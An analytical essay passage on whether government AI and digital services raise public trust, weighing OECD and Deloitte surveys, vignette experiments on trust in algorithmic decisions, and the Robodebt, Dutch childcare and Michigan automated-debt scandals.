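Trust in Britain appears to have risen or fallen depending on the survey. The OECD's figures show the four-point rise in trust in the national government already described. *State of the State*, an annual survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the think tank Re:State, measures whether people trust the government to deliver the outcomes they want. In the 2026 edition, which surveyed more than 5,800 people, net trust (the share who trust minus the share who don't) had fallen to −50, after improving from −45 to −40 following the 2024 election, according to Consultancy.uk's *Government must do more than lean on AI to restore public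 trust* (2026).

Both sets of figures could be right, because the OECD's comparison starts under an exhausted Conservative government and ends under Labour, while Deloitte's figures cover the period when the new government's popularity was fading. The questions also differ, and someone may trust ministers' intentions but doubt that they will deliver anything.

The OECD's British figures also look unreliable. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the news media apparently rose from 19% to 37%, and trust in regional government from 12% to 36%. Opinion rarely moves that far in two years without a great upheaval. A change in the sample or in how people answered may explain the rise, and could also have affected the figures for the government and the civil service. The British trend therefore deserves less weight than the others.

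Satisfaction with British hospitals and healthcare fell from 65% in 2020 to 31% in 2025, and satisfaction with schools fell from 49% to 33%. Sympathy for hospital staff in the first year of the pandemic probably raised the 2020 ratings, so the underlying decline may be smaller. In a Deloitte survey, no more than a third of people said digital technology had improved appointment booking, the speed of service or the outcome.

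Falling satisfaction and low trust in delivery fit the view that bad service damages trust, but they also fit a general pessimism that lowered both. Most people in Britain have not noticed better services, so the country cannot serve as an example of better services leaving trust unchanged.

### Ukraine and Albania

Ukraine has a good digital service, but the war makes its effect on trust hard to judge. The government released the Diia app in 2020 and an AI assistant in 2025. Ukrainians can carry their passport and driving licence in the app, and people who fled their homes during the war could use it to apply for help. Trust in the state's institutions rose steeply after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and later fell back. The app was available throughout, so it can't explain both the rise and the fall.

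Diia may still matter. A family that receives emergency money through an app may remember it for longer than a quick passport renewal. The national trend in trust mostly follows the war, so to find out whether Diia had an effect, researchers would have to compare people who relied on the app with similar people who didn't.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that had started as an assistant on the government's service portal. Rama said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Few citizens ever bid for a public contract, so nearly everyone would have to hear about cleaner tenders and believe what they heard, as the Pakistani villagers did with the news about their courts.

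Diella is therefore a test of whether the Albanian state can become more trustworthy, and only then of whether Albanians will trust it more. If contracts went to more bidders at lower prices, and fewer losing firms had grounds for complaint, the state would deserve more trust whether or not Albanians noticed. Giving software the title of minister is not evidence that the state has become more trustworthy or more trusted.

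### What national records can settle

The countries above were chosen for their fame or ambition. It is fairer to start from countries where satisfaction with administrative services is known to have risen. The OECD names six where it rose between 2023 and 2025. Satisfaction had already been rising in Australia, Denmark and Luxembourg, but had previously fallen in Ireland, Korea and Portugal.

| Country | Change in trust in government, in points | Parliament | Civil service |
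| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | +5 | +6 | +10 |
| Denmark | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Ireland | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Korea | +14 | +13 | +5 |
| Luxembourg | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Portugal | +8 | +6 | +2 |

Trust in the government rose in three of the six countries and was flat or lower in the others, so better service is not enough on its own. Still, the average rise was nearly 4 points, compared with less than 1 point across the 29 countries surveyed in both years, which gives some support to the view that better services can help rebuild trust.

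The civil service column makes that average weaker evidence for the effect of better services, because trust in the civil service should have risen most if services were responsible. In Korea and Portugal, trust in the government rose much more than trust in the civil service. A more likely cause in Korea is the election of a new president in June 2025, after the previous one was removed. Only Australia has the pattern that better services should produce, with trust in the civil service rising twice as much as trust in the government. It is the strongest single case here for the view that better services rebuild trust, though one country in six could show that pattern by luck.

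Adding more countries would help less than one might think, because trust moves so much for other reasons. Across 27 countries with figures for both years, the change in trust in the government between 2023 and 2025 had a standard deviation of about 7 points. For the civil service it was about 4. Suppose half of a group of countries raised satisfaction to Luxembourg's level and half did not. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of countries needed in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

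Countries in each half = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Earlier calculations from the OECD's regressions put the effect at 1.2 points for the government and 3.6 for the civil service.

| Institution | Standard deviation | Effect | Countries needed in each half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National government | 7 | 1.2 | 16 × 34 = about 540 |
| Civil service | 4 | 3.6 | 16 × 1.2 = about 20 |

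The world has only about 200 countries, so a comparison between countries could never detect an effect on trust in government as small as the regressions imply. Estonia's falling trust is equally consistent with digital services having no effect and with their keeping trust a point or two higher than it would otherwise have been.

Forty countries might be enough for the civil service, but half of them would have to raise satisfaction by almost 20 points within two years. The average rise between 2023 and 2025 was 2 points.

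## How people react when a machine does the work

National records can't isolate the effect of AI, because too much else changes at the same time. Survey experiments come closer. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario, called a vignette, give each participant one at random, and ask everyone the same questions. If the versions differ only in whether an official or software does the work, any reliable difference in the answers comes from who or what did the work.

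That condition is hard to meet, because the usual case for AI is that it works faster and makes fewer mistakes. An experiment that compares a slow official with a fast machine measures two things added together:

Difference in trust = effect of the better service + effect of using a machine

The invented scores below, for trust in government on a scale of 1 to 7, show how one effect can hide the other.

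| | Slow service | Fast service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official does the work | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| AI does the work | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Here, faster service raises the score by 0.7 points, and using AI instead of an official lowers it by 0.2. Researchers who compare only the slow official with the fast AI will find a gain of 0.5 and may conclude that people like the machine, although a faster official would have pleased them more. A minister who can't afford more officials might accept the 0.5 gain, but only a comparison within one column shows whether the machine itself reduces trust.

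### The same work under a different label

The closest test of how people react concerns risk assessments, which banks, hospitals and police forces use to judge how likely someone is to default, fall ill or reoffend. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people trust an assessment less, and think it less fair, when they believe an algorithm made it, even if it is identical to a human's.

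People don't always penalise work done by a machine. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment that asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. They did not systematically favour the human answers. In a Hungarian experiment, 2,100 people trusted decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring and transport more when humans were involved, but not decisions about financial investments.

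One reading is that people mind a machine more when it judges a person than when it answers a question or does a calculation. If so, GOV.UK Chat would lose little trust for being software, and a system that decides disability claims would lose more. Other researchers have proposed that part of the aversion is a bias against whatever is unusual in a given setting. If they are right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes common in government offices.

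### Why people may want a human

Procedural fairness is whether people think a decision was reached in a neutral, respectful and explained way, whatever its result. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural fairness to argue that the most important reason people comply with almost any law is how officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. Many public services have to turn some applicants down. AI can make those refusals faster, but applicants who still trust the office afterwards will do so because of how it treated them.

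A man who loses a benefit because he missed an appointment on the day his mother went into hospital may want three things from the person who handles his complaint. He may want to explain what happened, which the form gave him no space to do, to know which rule he broke, partly so that he can appeal, and to have somebody answerable if the decision is wrong. He might not expect software to take his explanation into account, because people tend to believe that algorithms are inflexible and can't consider individual circumstances, according to research summarised in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

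A current language model can respond patiently to a long account of a family emergency, which an official with forty people waiting may not do. It can also explain a rule in plain words. Accountability is harder to provide. A manager can discipline a careless caseworker but not software, so responsibility has to fall on whoever chose the software or approved its decisions.

It is also possible that people care about procedure mainly because it helps them get the result they want. Engel describes a laboratory experiment on a related idea, influence over decisions. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one or more of ten organisations. They could pay for a say in which ones. The more influence they could have, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most participants also expected, correctly, that others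 would choose organisations that they themselves approved of. Engel and colleagues concluded that people bought influence to steer the money. If people value a hearing from a human official for the same reason, an AI system that reliably reached the right decision could make up for much of what they lose by not having that hearing.

### The benefits and the risks of AI, side by side

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the ministers' claim, because it measures trust in the government itself. The paper starts from principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. Here, citizens are the principal and the AI system is the agent. The theory suggests three worries: people can't see how the system decides,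 the state can't manage without it, and nobody can effectively challenge it.

The researchers recruited about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three vignettes, about checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. For each vignette, they saw a randomly chosen version out of five. In the first version, officials do the work. In the second, AI does it and brings advantages such as faster refunds and lower costs. The other three repeat these advantages and each add a paragraph about one of the three worries.

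Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make "quick and good decisions". They used the same scale to say whether the country was losing control over important government decisions and whether "anonymous forces" decided things that affected their lives.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
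| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the state now depends on the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but people can't effectively challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When participants read only about the benefits, trust rose by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations. That is more than three times the gain from truthful news about kept promises in Buenos Aires. Each of the added paragraphs lowered trust by about a full point, leaving it about half a point below baseline.

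The half-point gain comes from the diagonal comparison in the invented table above. In the welfare vignette, officials often take four to six weeks to process a standard application, they make mistakes, and applicants suffer hardship while they wait. The AI approves simple cases within 24 hours and applies the rules consistently. Participants were therefore comparing a bad service with a good one, and the experiment can't show how they would have felt about officials who worked just as fast.

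The wording of the questions probably inflates the gain in trust. One of the two trust statements mentions quick decisions, so people could agree with it simply because the vignette described them. The vignettes also ask people to imagine that their country works in a certain way, so some may have rated the imaginary government instead of the real one.

The drops are easy to overstate too, because the added paragraphs describe harm that has already happened. In the tax version of the challenge vignette, the department has laid off so many staff that the remaining humans rubber-stamp the machine's proposals. The text calls the result "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Few readers would trust a government after that, whether or not AI was involved. The text also mentions "an anonymous machine", and the question about control that follows is about anonymous forces.

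The second row shows that participants who read only about the benefits of an improved service still felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Worse service can't explain that increase. These participants trusted the government more but felt that people had less control over it, so the result is doubtful evidence of a revival in democratic trust. Among those who read about the beneficial AI, 23% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 45% of those who read about officials. Wuttke and colleagues think the vignette largely satisfied the demand for more AI.

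Results differed across the three tasks, though some of the differences may be due to chance. The benefits of AI raised trust by 0.67 points for welfare, 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail. In the welfare vignettes, the paragraphs on dependence and on challenging decisions lowered trust by only about 0.2 points compared with officials, a difference that could be due to chance. People may forgive a faulty machine more readily when the human alternative leaves claimants without money for weeks. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and similarly found that opinion depends on the sector as well as on how well the technology works.

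Wuttke and colleagues worry about what they call "failure by success". Early gains win support for AI, governments use it more widely, and people then learn about its drawbacks and trust the government less. The experiment shows what could happen if citizens learned of serious drawbacks, but not whether they will learn of them.

### Explanations, safeguards and promises

If unfair or secretive systems reduce trust, fairness and openness might protect it. An American experiment from June 2019 tested which of these qualities matters most. The researchers gave 1,460 people a vignette about an algorithm that predicts either which children are at risk of abuse or which defendants will miss their trial. Some versions described the system as biased, secretive or leaving no room for a human response. Participants rated their trust in its decisions from −10 to 10.

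Bias lowered trust by 1.3 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and secrecy lowered it by 0.8 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. The absence of a human lowered it by 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liberals and conservatives ranked the three problems in the same order, although conservatives liked the algorithms more to begin with.

In the experiment, people seemed to care more about whether the system treated people equally than about having a human decide. Software could in principle meet that standard of procedural fairness. However, the experiment measured trust in an algorithm's decisions and had no version in which a person made them, so it provides little evidence about trust in government.

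A government can be open about an algorithm by publishing it for experts to inspect or by telling applicants why the system turned them down. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested both with two vignettes, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, which makes sense because few applicants could read the code. Trust in the human decision-maker also rose slightly, and the ministers' argument depends on this kind of spillover. But the effects were not consistent across the two cases, so a department can't count on explanations working everywhere.

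Promises about good conduct seem to do less to build trust. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest told Belgians about three government AI projects for spotting potholes, predicting tax fraud and following crowds through their mobile phones. All participants read that independent experts had questions about privacy and how the software reached its decisions. Some also read what the government was doing about these concerns. In one experiment, the measures included independent data lawyers and a rule that every AI decision must be explainable. In the other, they included tests for discrimination, secure records of who had seen the data and a civil servant to check each result.

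Hardly any of this made a difference. Information on fairness and security may have helped slightly, but that result was not robust. People's existing attitudes mattered far more. Those who worried about privacy had less trust in the projects, supported them less and were less willing to share data. People who had experienced or feared discrimination also tended to have lower trust and support. Kleizen and colleagues advise governments not to expect "short-term wonders" from well-designed projects.

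Other researchers found in 2023 that people see AI in public services as fairer and more acceptable when it is accurate and open, decisions can be appealed, and private companies are not involved. The two results may be compatible, because people can prefer a system with an appeals process and still not believe a government that says it has one. Interviews by Kleizen and colleagues are consistent with this. Campaign groups judged government AI in general by its well-known failures rather than judging each project by its safeguards, so real scandals may matter more than any assurance.

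Safeguards are still worth having because they can make a department more trustworthy long before they make people trust it. For example, an official who catches a wrong decision spares someone a wrongful debt, whether or not the public hears about it.

### Where people prefer the machine

People prefer a human decision-maker when they expect that person to treat them decently. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) compares police officers with red-light cameras. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the same case, describes the set-up as a mock local news story about a city choosing between the two for a dangerous junction. Black participants who saw a picture of a local police force that didn't look like its community were more likely to rate the camera as fairer than an officer. White participants showed no such difference.

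A traffic camera photographs every driver who crosses the line, whereas an officer chooses whom to stop. The camera therefore offers some protection to a driver who expects that choice to go against him. Experiments on sharing out scarce resources show the same pattern. Participants thought AI was more impartial than humans and valued impartiality, but still preferred a human to decide. Their preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias.

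Another remedy for a biased office is to hire different people. In an experiment on decisions by officials and AI, participants preferred officials from racial minorities to AI, and this preference was strongest among members of minorities. When no such official was available, members of minorities had no clear preference between the AI and an official from another group. People may therefore welcome AI much more when it replaces officials they distrust than when it replaces officials they would choose.

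By the same reasoning, AI should gain the most trust where people think officials take bribes, which is the hope behind Diella, Albania's system for public tenders. But people who distrust a clerk often also distrust the government that buys the software. The red-light camera is simple and anyone can see its rule, whereas a dishonest government has many ways to cheat with a secret program that ranks bidders.

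AI can also help people be heard. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experience of a policy issue. Other people can then explore those experiences on screen next to the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 participants, those who explored the display thought the process more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other people's views better, even though every participant saw decisions go against their wishes.

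This matters more for democracy than a faster refund, because a political system has to keep the loyalty of people who lose. It is also a more direct route to trust in representative institutions, since the OECD's regressions link that trust more strongly to having a say than to satisfaction with services. However, the sample is small, and the study did not compare the AI with a human interviewer. Participants may have been persuaded by other citizens' experiences, with the AI serving only as a cheap way to collect them.

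### What people expect from government AI

The OECD survey of late 2025 asked how confident people were that government agencies would achieve six things in using AI.

| Expected result | Share confident (6 to 10 out of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
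| Openness about how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People expect more of AI's results than of how fairly and openly it reaches them. This fits the British experiment, in which AI increased both trust and the feeling of having lost control. It is also a problem for the claim that AI can rebuild trust, because a person's goodwill after an unfavourable decision would depend on fairness and openness.

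The 35% counted as expecting none of the six, whom the OECD labels "very skeptical", include anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question, so the figure doesn't necessarily show settled hostility. For each item, up to a quarter of respondents gave one of those answers. Half of all respondents said they had only a general idea of what AI means, and the OECD cautions against treating these views as informed and stable. People can be more positive when the questions are more concrete. In another OECD survey, from 2024, 40% thought that using AI to help process applications for social programmes was good for users, and 25% thought it was not.

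People who trust their national government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. The same pattern doesn't hold between countries, since scepticism is unusually common in Latvia, where trust is low, and also in Norway and Iceland, where trust is high.

Most respondents have never knowingly dealt with a government AI system, so their expectations of one largely reflect their views of the agencies that would use it. Within a country, people who think the government means well will expect it to use AI well. The strongest predictor in the OECD's model is confidence in the government's regulation of new technologies. People who have it are confident about roughly 0.75 more of the six results, on average, than similar people who don't. Confidence in regulation and confidence in the results may be mostly the same judgement.

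Countries also differ in the age of their populations. Among people under 30, 24% expect none of the six benefits, compared with 41% of those aged 50 or over, although older people trust their governments slightly more. An older country could therefore have more trust and less optimism, but the effect of age on optimism is small. If 20% more of one country's population were over 50 instead of under 30, the share expecting no benefits would be only about 3 percentage points higher (0.2 × 17). The OECD also mentions differences in culture and experience with digital services.

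Another possible explanation is that people compare AI with the officials they are used to. If officials already do the job well, AI has more to beat. Suppose, with invented numbers on a 0 to 10 scale:

Confidence in government AI = 5 + 0.4 × own trust − 0.4 × average trust in the country

Within any one country, a person who is one point more trusting is 0.4 points more confident. But a country with an average trust of 7 and one with an average of 4 both have an average confidence of exactly 5, because an opposing country-level effect cancels out the individual one. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but it fits the red-light camera, which appealed to people who had the least faith in the alternative.

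Governments therefore can't rely on a trusting public to welcome AI. Within each country, the people whose trust ministers most want to win back are the least likely to expect any benefit from it. Among people who feel they may face discrimination, 40% expect none of the six benefits.

### Scenarios and real use

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from people who read about AI and then answered questions. Reading about a service is a poor substitute for using it, and the results overstate some reactions and understate others.

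Scenarios probably exaggerate the penalty for using a machine, because everyone who reads them learns that a machine did the work. Wuttke and colleagues, for example, kept each vignette on screen for at least 30 seconds. A taxpayer whose refund comes early will often not know that software checked the return, so she won't object to it. If the British vignettes are a guide, she won't feel a loss of control either.

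Scenarios may also understate how strongly people react to their own bad experiences. In the Belgian study, one respondent wrote that their benefits had stopped because a computer had mixed up their date with their mother's. Reassurance about human checks is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that. The people who deal with government AI directly may not be a fair sample of those it affects, since someone suspected of fraud is in a different position from someone asking about childcare. The OECD found that public-facing services were the most common use among 200 government projects, but the Beeck Center's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* argues that a significant share of government AI is used to look for fraud, noncompliance and other risks.

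There is less evidence from real users, and most of it concerns outcomes other than trust. The GOV.UK Chat pilots had no comparison group served by humans and didn't measure trust in the government. The experiment on AI help with messages to civil servants found a gain in trust, but only in people's first reactions.

The scenario experiments are therefore best at predicting how people respond to news about government AI, and the direction of the effects they found is more reliable than the size. News of a better service raises trust for the moment, and news of bias or secrecy lowers it. None of the experiments tested the situation a government is most likely to create by not disclosing its use of AI, in which people are happy with a service for a year and then learn that a machine had been making the decisions.

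## What automated failures do to trust

Any system that decides benefit claims will get some of them wrong. The effect on trust depends partly on how much trust a bad experience destroys compared with how much a good one earns. In *Assessing the relation between satisfaction with public service delivery and trust*, Kampen, Van de Walle and Bouckaert (2006) found that a bad experience with a public agency affected trust much more than a good one did, after allowing for people's general attitude to government. They concluded that agencies would gain more trust by having fewer disappointed clients than by having more very pleased ones.

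### How much more a bad experience counts

In a 2021 poll by the Partnership for Public Service, 85% of Americans who reported bad experiences with the federal government distrusted it and 14% trusted it. Among those who reported good experiences, 64% trusted it and 34% didn't. Whether bad experiences affect trust more than good ones depends on how many people would trust the government without any strong experience of it. If 50% would, a bad experience lowers trust by 36 points and a good one raises it by 14, so the bad one has 2.6 times the effect. If 39% would, each changes trust by 25 points. People who already distrusted the government may also have been more likely to rate their experiences as bad.

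Criminologists have studied the question more closely, because they have long argued about whether good policing can win trust. Skogan compared eight surveys from American cities, Russia, and England and Wales. People who had recently had a bad encounter with the police were much less confident in them than people with no recent contact, while those who had had a good encounter were only slightly more confident. All eight were one-off surveys, however, so they can't establish that the encounters caused these differences.

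An Australian study surveyed the same people twice and asked whether they had dealt with the police in between. The table compares 1,102 people by how their encounter turned out and reports changes in standard deviations.

| Attitude | Encounter went better than expected | Encounter went worse than expected | Loss ÷ gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The police treat people fairly | +0.27 | −0.37 | 1.4 |
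| The police are effective | No clear change | −0.54 | Very large |
| I have a duty to obey the police | +0.58 | −0.28 | 0.5 |

Bad encounters affected people's views of effectiveness more than good ones did, their views of fairness about equally, and their sense of duty to obey less. The stronger effect on views of effectiveness is a problem for the claim about AI, since faster and more accurate services are supposed to demonstrate competence. *Evaluating the relative impact of positive and negative encounters with police* (2016), a randomised experiment with traffic stops, found a milder imbalance, in which fair treatment had some effect but tended to have a weaker one than unfair treatment.

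People who only hear about a service seem to react less evenly, responding more to criticism than to praise. Gillissen, Goubin and de Blok (2026), in *Public Service Experiences*, told 5,331 Europeans that their local council was moving its services online and showed most of them comments from other residents. When the comments criticised both the results and the way the service worked, trust in the council fell by 0.15 points from an average of 3.21. Wholly positive comments changed it by only 0.01, which could easily be chance. Evaluations fell by 0.70 points after the bad comments, about six times the 0.11-point rise after the good ones.

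### The break-even rule

Suppose a good encounter raises a person's trust by an amount g, a bad one lowers it by k times as much, and a share p of encounters are bad. The average change in trust per encounter is then

(1 − p) × g − p × k × g = g × (1 − (1 + k) × p)

Average trust rises only while p, the share of encounters that go badly, is below 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is the trust lost in a bad encounter divided by the trust gained in a good one. If k is 4, the limit is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

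| Cost of a bad encounter, relative to the gain from a good one (k) | Share of bad encounters at which trust stops rising |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 (duty to obey the police) | 67% |
| 1.4 (fairness of the police) | 42% |
| 4 (illustration) | 20% |
| 6.4 (evaluations after reading others' comments) | 14% |

The 20% limit assumes that every encounter is either good or bad, but many leave no impression. If a share n of encounters don't change trust, the limit becomes (1 − n) ÷ (1 + k). If 60% of encounters leave no impression and k is still 4, trust starts to fall once more than 8% of all encounters are bad.

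Under the rule, an automation project can also reduce trust even if it improves more encounters than it worsens. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, new software turns 10 forgettable encounters into good ones and 3 into bad ones. With k at 4, the balance is 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, so trust falls. If the software had instead turned 3 bad encounters into forgettable ones, the gain would have been 3 × 4 = 12.

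Other people may hear about a failure. If each bad encounter reaches m people, and each of them loses j times what a good encounter earns, the limit falls to

1 ÷ (1 + k + m × j)

If ten people hear of each failure and each loses half as much trust as a good encounter adds, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If 60% of encounters are forgettable, it falls to 4%. The rule leaves out good news because the European experiment found no gain in trust from reading about other people's good experiences. The news about courts in Pakistan did raise trust, so a department with a striking improvement to report might recover some of the loss.

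Newspapers can spread news of a failure to millions of people. If a scandal reaches 10 million people and lowers each person's trust by half as much as a good encounter raises it, the government needs 5 million good encounters to make up for it.

The value of k also depends on what went wrong. A slow reply and a false accusation of fraud are both bad encounters, but there is no reason to think they reduce trust by the same amount. In each of the three cases below, an automated system was involved in wrongly telling people they owed the government money.

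### Australia's Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains that the department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

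Spreading a year's income evenly across fortnights could create false debts. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight when averaged over the year, so the system would wrongly attribute A$500 of unreported income to each fortnight she claimed. If she couldn't explain the discrepancy, the department would treat the apparent overpayment as a debt, which it could deduct from later benefits, take from her tax refund or recover from her bank account.

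Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The department collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and that the Royal Commission heard from their mothers.

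Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and wrongly said that the way of assessing income would not change. A tribunal later rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but lasted almost three more years.

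The Royal Commission found in its July 2023 report that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Commission's documents also led to a second court settlement in June 2026, of up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million agreed in 2021. Beach expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

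### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, the authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications staff should check, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

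Most of the harm came from officials and the law. The model selected whom to examine, but people decided that small errors justified full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that approach until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament, civil servants and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but it was still working through claims years later.

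### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In 2013 Michigan introduced software that checked unemployment claims against employers' records for signs of fraud. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

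Michigan's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and the state seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used a news report about one couple, Lindsay and Justin Perry, in its experiments. The state fined Justin US$10,000 after he lost his job as a chef. The couple lost three years of tax refunds and their van, and filed for bankruptcy. Michigan later reversed the charge and paid back US$6,000.

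Michigan stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself in 2015. The state's review found that more than nine in ten of the fully automated fraud findings it examined were wrong. In 2022, nine years after the system began, Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

### What happened to trust afterwards

The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system", according to Flew in *The other cost of Robodebt*. The commission based this judgement on testimony and documents. No survey seems to have measured the victims' trust before the scheme, so nobody can say how much their trust fell.

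Australia's official survey of trust in public services began in March 2019, according to APS Reform's *Trust in Australian public services*. The Robodebt scheme was almost four years old by then. Trust peaked at 62% during the pandemic, the same period in which the Prime Minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in June 2020 and the government decided to cancel the debts. It was back at 62% in 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results*.

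Other Australian figures don't isolate the scheme's effect on trust either. The polling company Roy Morgan found that distrust of the federal government fell in 2019, the year the scheme ended, and had risen by June 2021. It attributes the rise to bushfires, the end of pandemic wage support, scandals in parliament and vaccine delays. YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most* reports that Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, came last of 17 services for trust in a 2023 official survey, at 63%. But Centrelink might have come last without the scheme, because benefits agencies refuse people money.

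National averages would miss most of the damage even if the surveys had started earlier. About 433,000 people is around 2% of Australian adults, so if all of them had stopped trusting the government, the national share would have fallen by 2 points at most, which is less than the margin of error of about 3 points in a survey of 1,000 people. In the Netherlands, even 50,000 wronged parents would be less than 0.4% of adults. Dutch trust in the government fell steeply after an early pandemic peak, but the fall also coincided with lockdowns and the longest coalition talks in the country's history. There appears to be no before-and-after measure of claimants' trust in Michigan.

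One victim of Australia's Robodebt scheme told a Senate inquiry, "I really lost my trust in the government", after officials wrongly insisted that the victim's circumstances had changed. *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces the quotation from the committee's report. *Distress amplification* (2023), by the Australian think tank Per Capita, found that unemployed people tended to react more strongly to the debt notices, plausibly because of their earlier dealings with the welfare system. It studied feelings about the notices rather than trust in government, but it suggests that the harm was worst for those who depended most on the state.

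Australia's large rise in trust in the civil service, one of the optimists' better cases, may partly be a return to normal after bad news. The rise is measured from the OECD's 2023 survey, which came a few months after the Royal Commission's report.

### Whether distrust spreads to other agencies and to AI

A scandal at one agency matters more to a government if people who read about it come to distrust other agencies. APS Reform's *Barriers and enablers to trust in Australian public services* reports that poor service from one department lowers trust in other public services, although people can tell the services apart when asked. It also reports that people blame politicians for bad services because politicians make the policies. If so, service failures may affect trust in representative institutions more easily than successes do.

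Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, they described the same mistake as made by either an algorithm or a person, then asked how likely a different algorithm or person was to make a similar one. In one study, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care fell from 56 hours to 32. They rated the likelihood of miscalculations in Kentucky at 5.32 out of 7 if an algorithm did the work there, and 4.84 if a person did.

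The researchers attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are all much alike. The gap almost disappeared when participants read that the algorithms differed, and it also disappeared when a person kept an oversight role. But those participants only read about that role, and the Belgian experiments suggest that a government's description of its own safeguards may not reassure people.

In another study, participants read about a failure in child protection in Pennsylvania, then rated their trust in Rhode Island's police at 2.52 out of 7 if the police used an algorithm and 4.02 if they used a person. Distrust may have spread from one service to the other, but the study had no comparison group that hadn't read about a failure. Some of the 1.5-point gap may exist because people have less trust in police who use a machine to judge people, even without hearing of a failure. Participants who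 read about an algorithm's mistake were also less inclined to apply for public services that used one, so a scandal in one place could leave people elsewhere without money they are entitled to.

Longoni and colleagues consider it largely unwarranted to generalise from one agency's automated failure to other agencies, because agencies usually buy or build separate systems. Those systems are becoming less separate. If many departments use the same few language models, a fault in one department's system may well be present in the others, and people would be right to generalise from it.

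Flew writes that Robodebt damaged trust in AI and automation as well as in government, but gives no measurements. At most, experiments make it plausible that distrust spreads in this way.

### Which of these faults a modern AI system would share

Robodebt applied arithmetic, the Michigan system relied largely on rules, and the Dutch one used a statistical score. None of them was a language model, and many of their faults came from decisions by the people who ran them.

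| Fault | Where it occurred | Would a modern AI system share it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crude rule that ignored people's circumstances | All three | Less often, if it can read the relevant documents |
| No official checked the case properly | Australia and Michigan; Dutch staff checked cases without knowing the reason for the score | Only if the department allows it |
| The accused had to prove their innocence | All three | Only if the department requires it |
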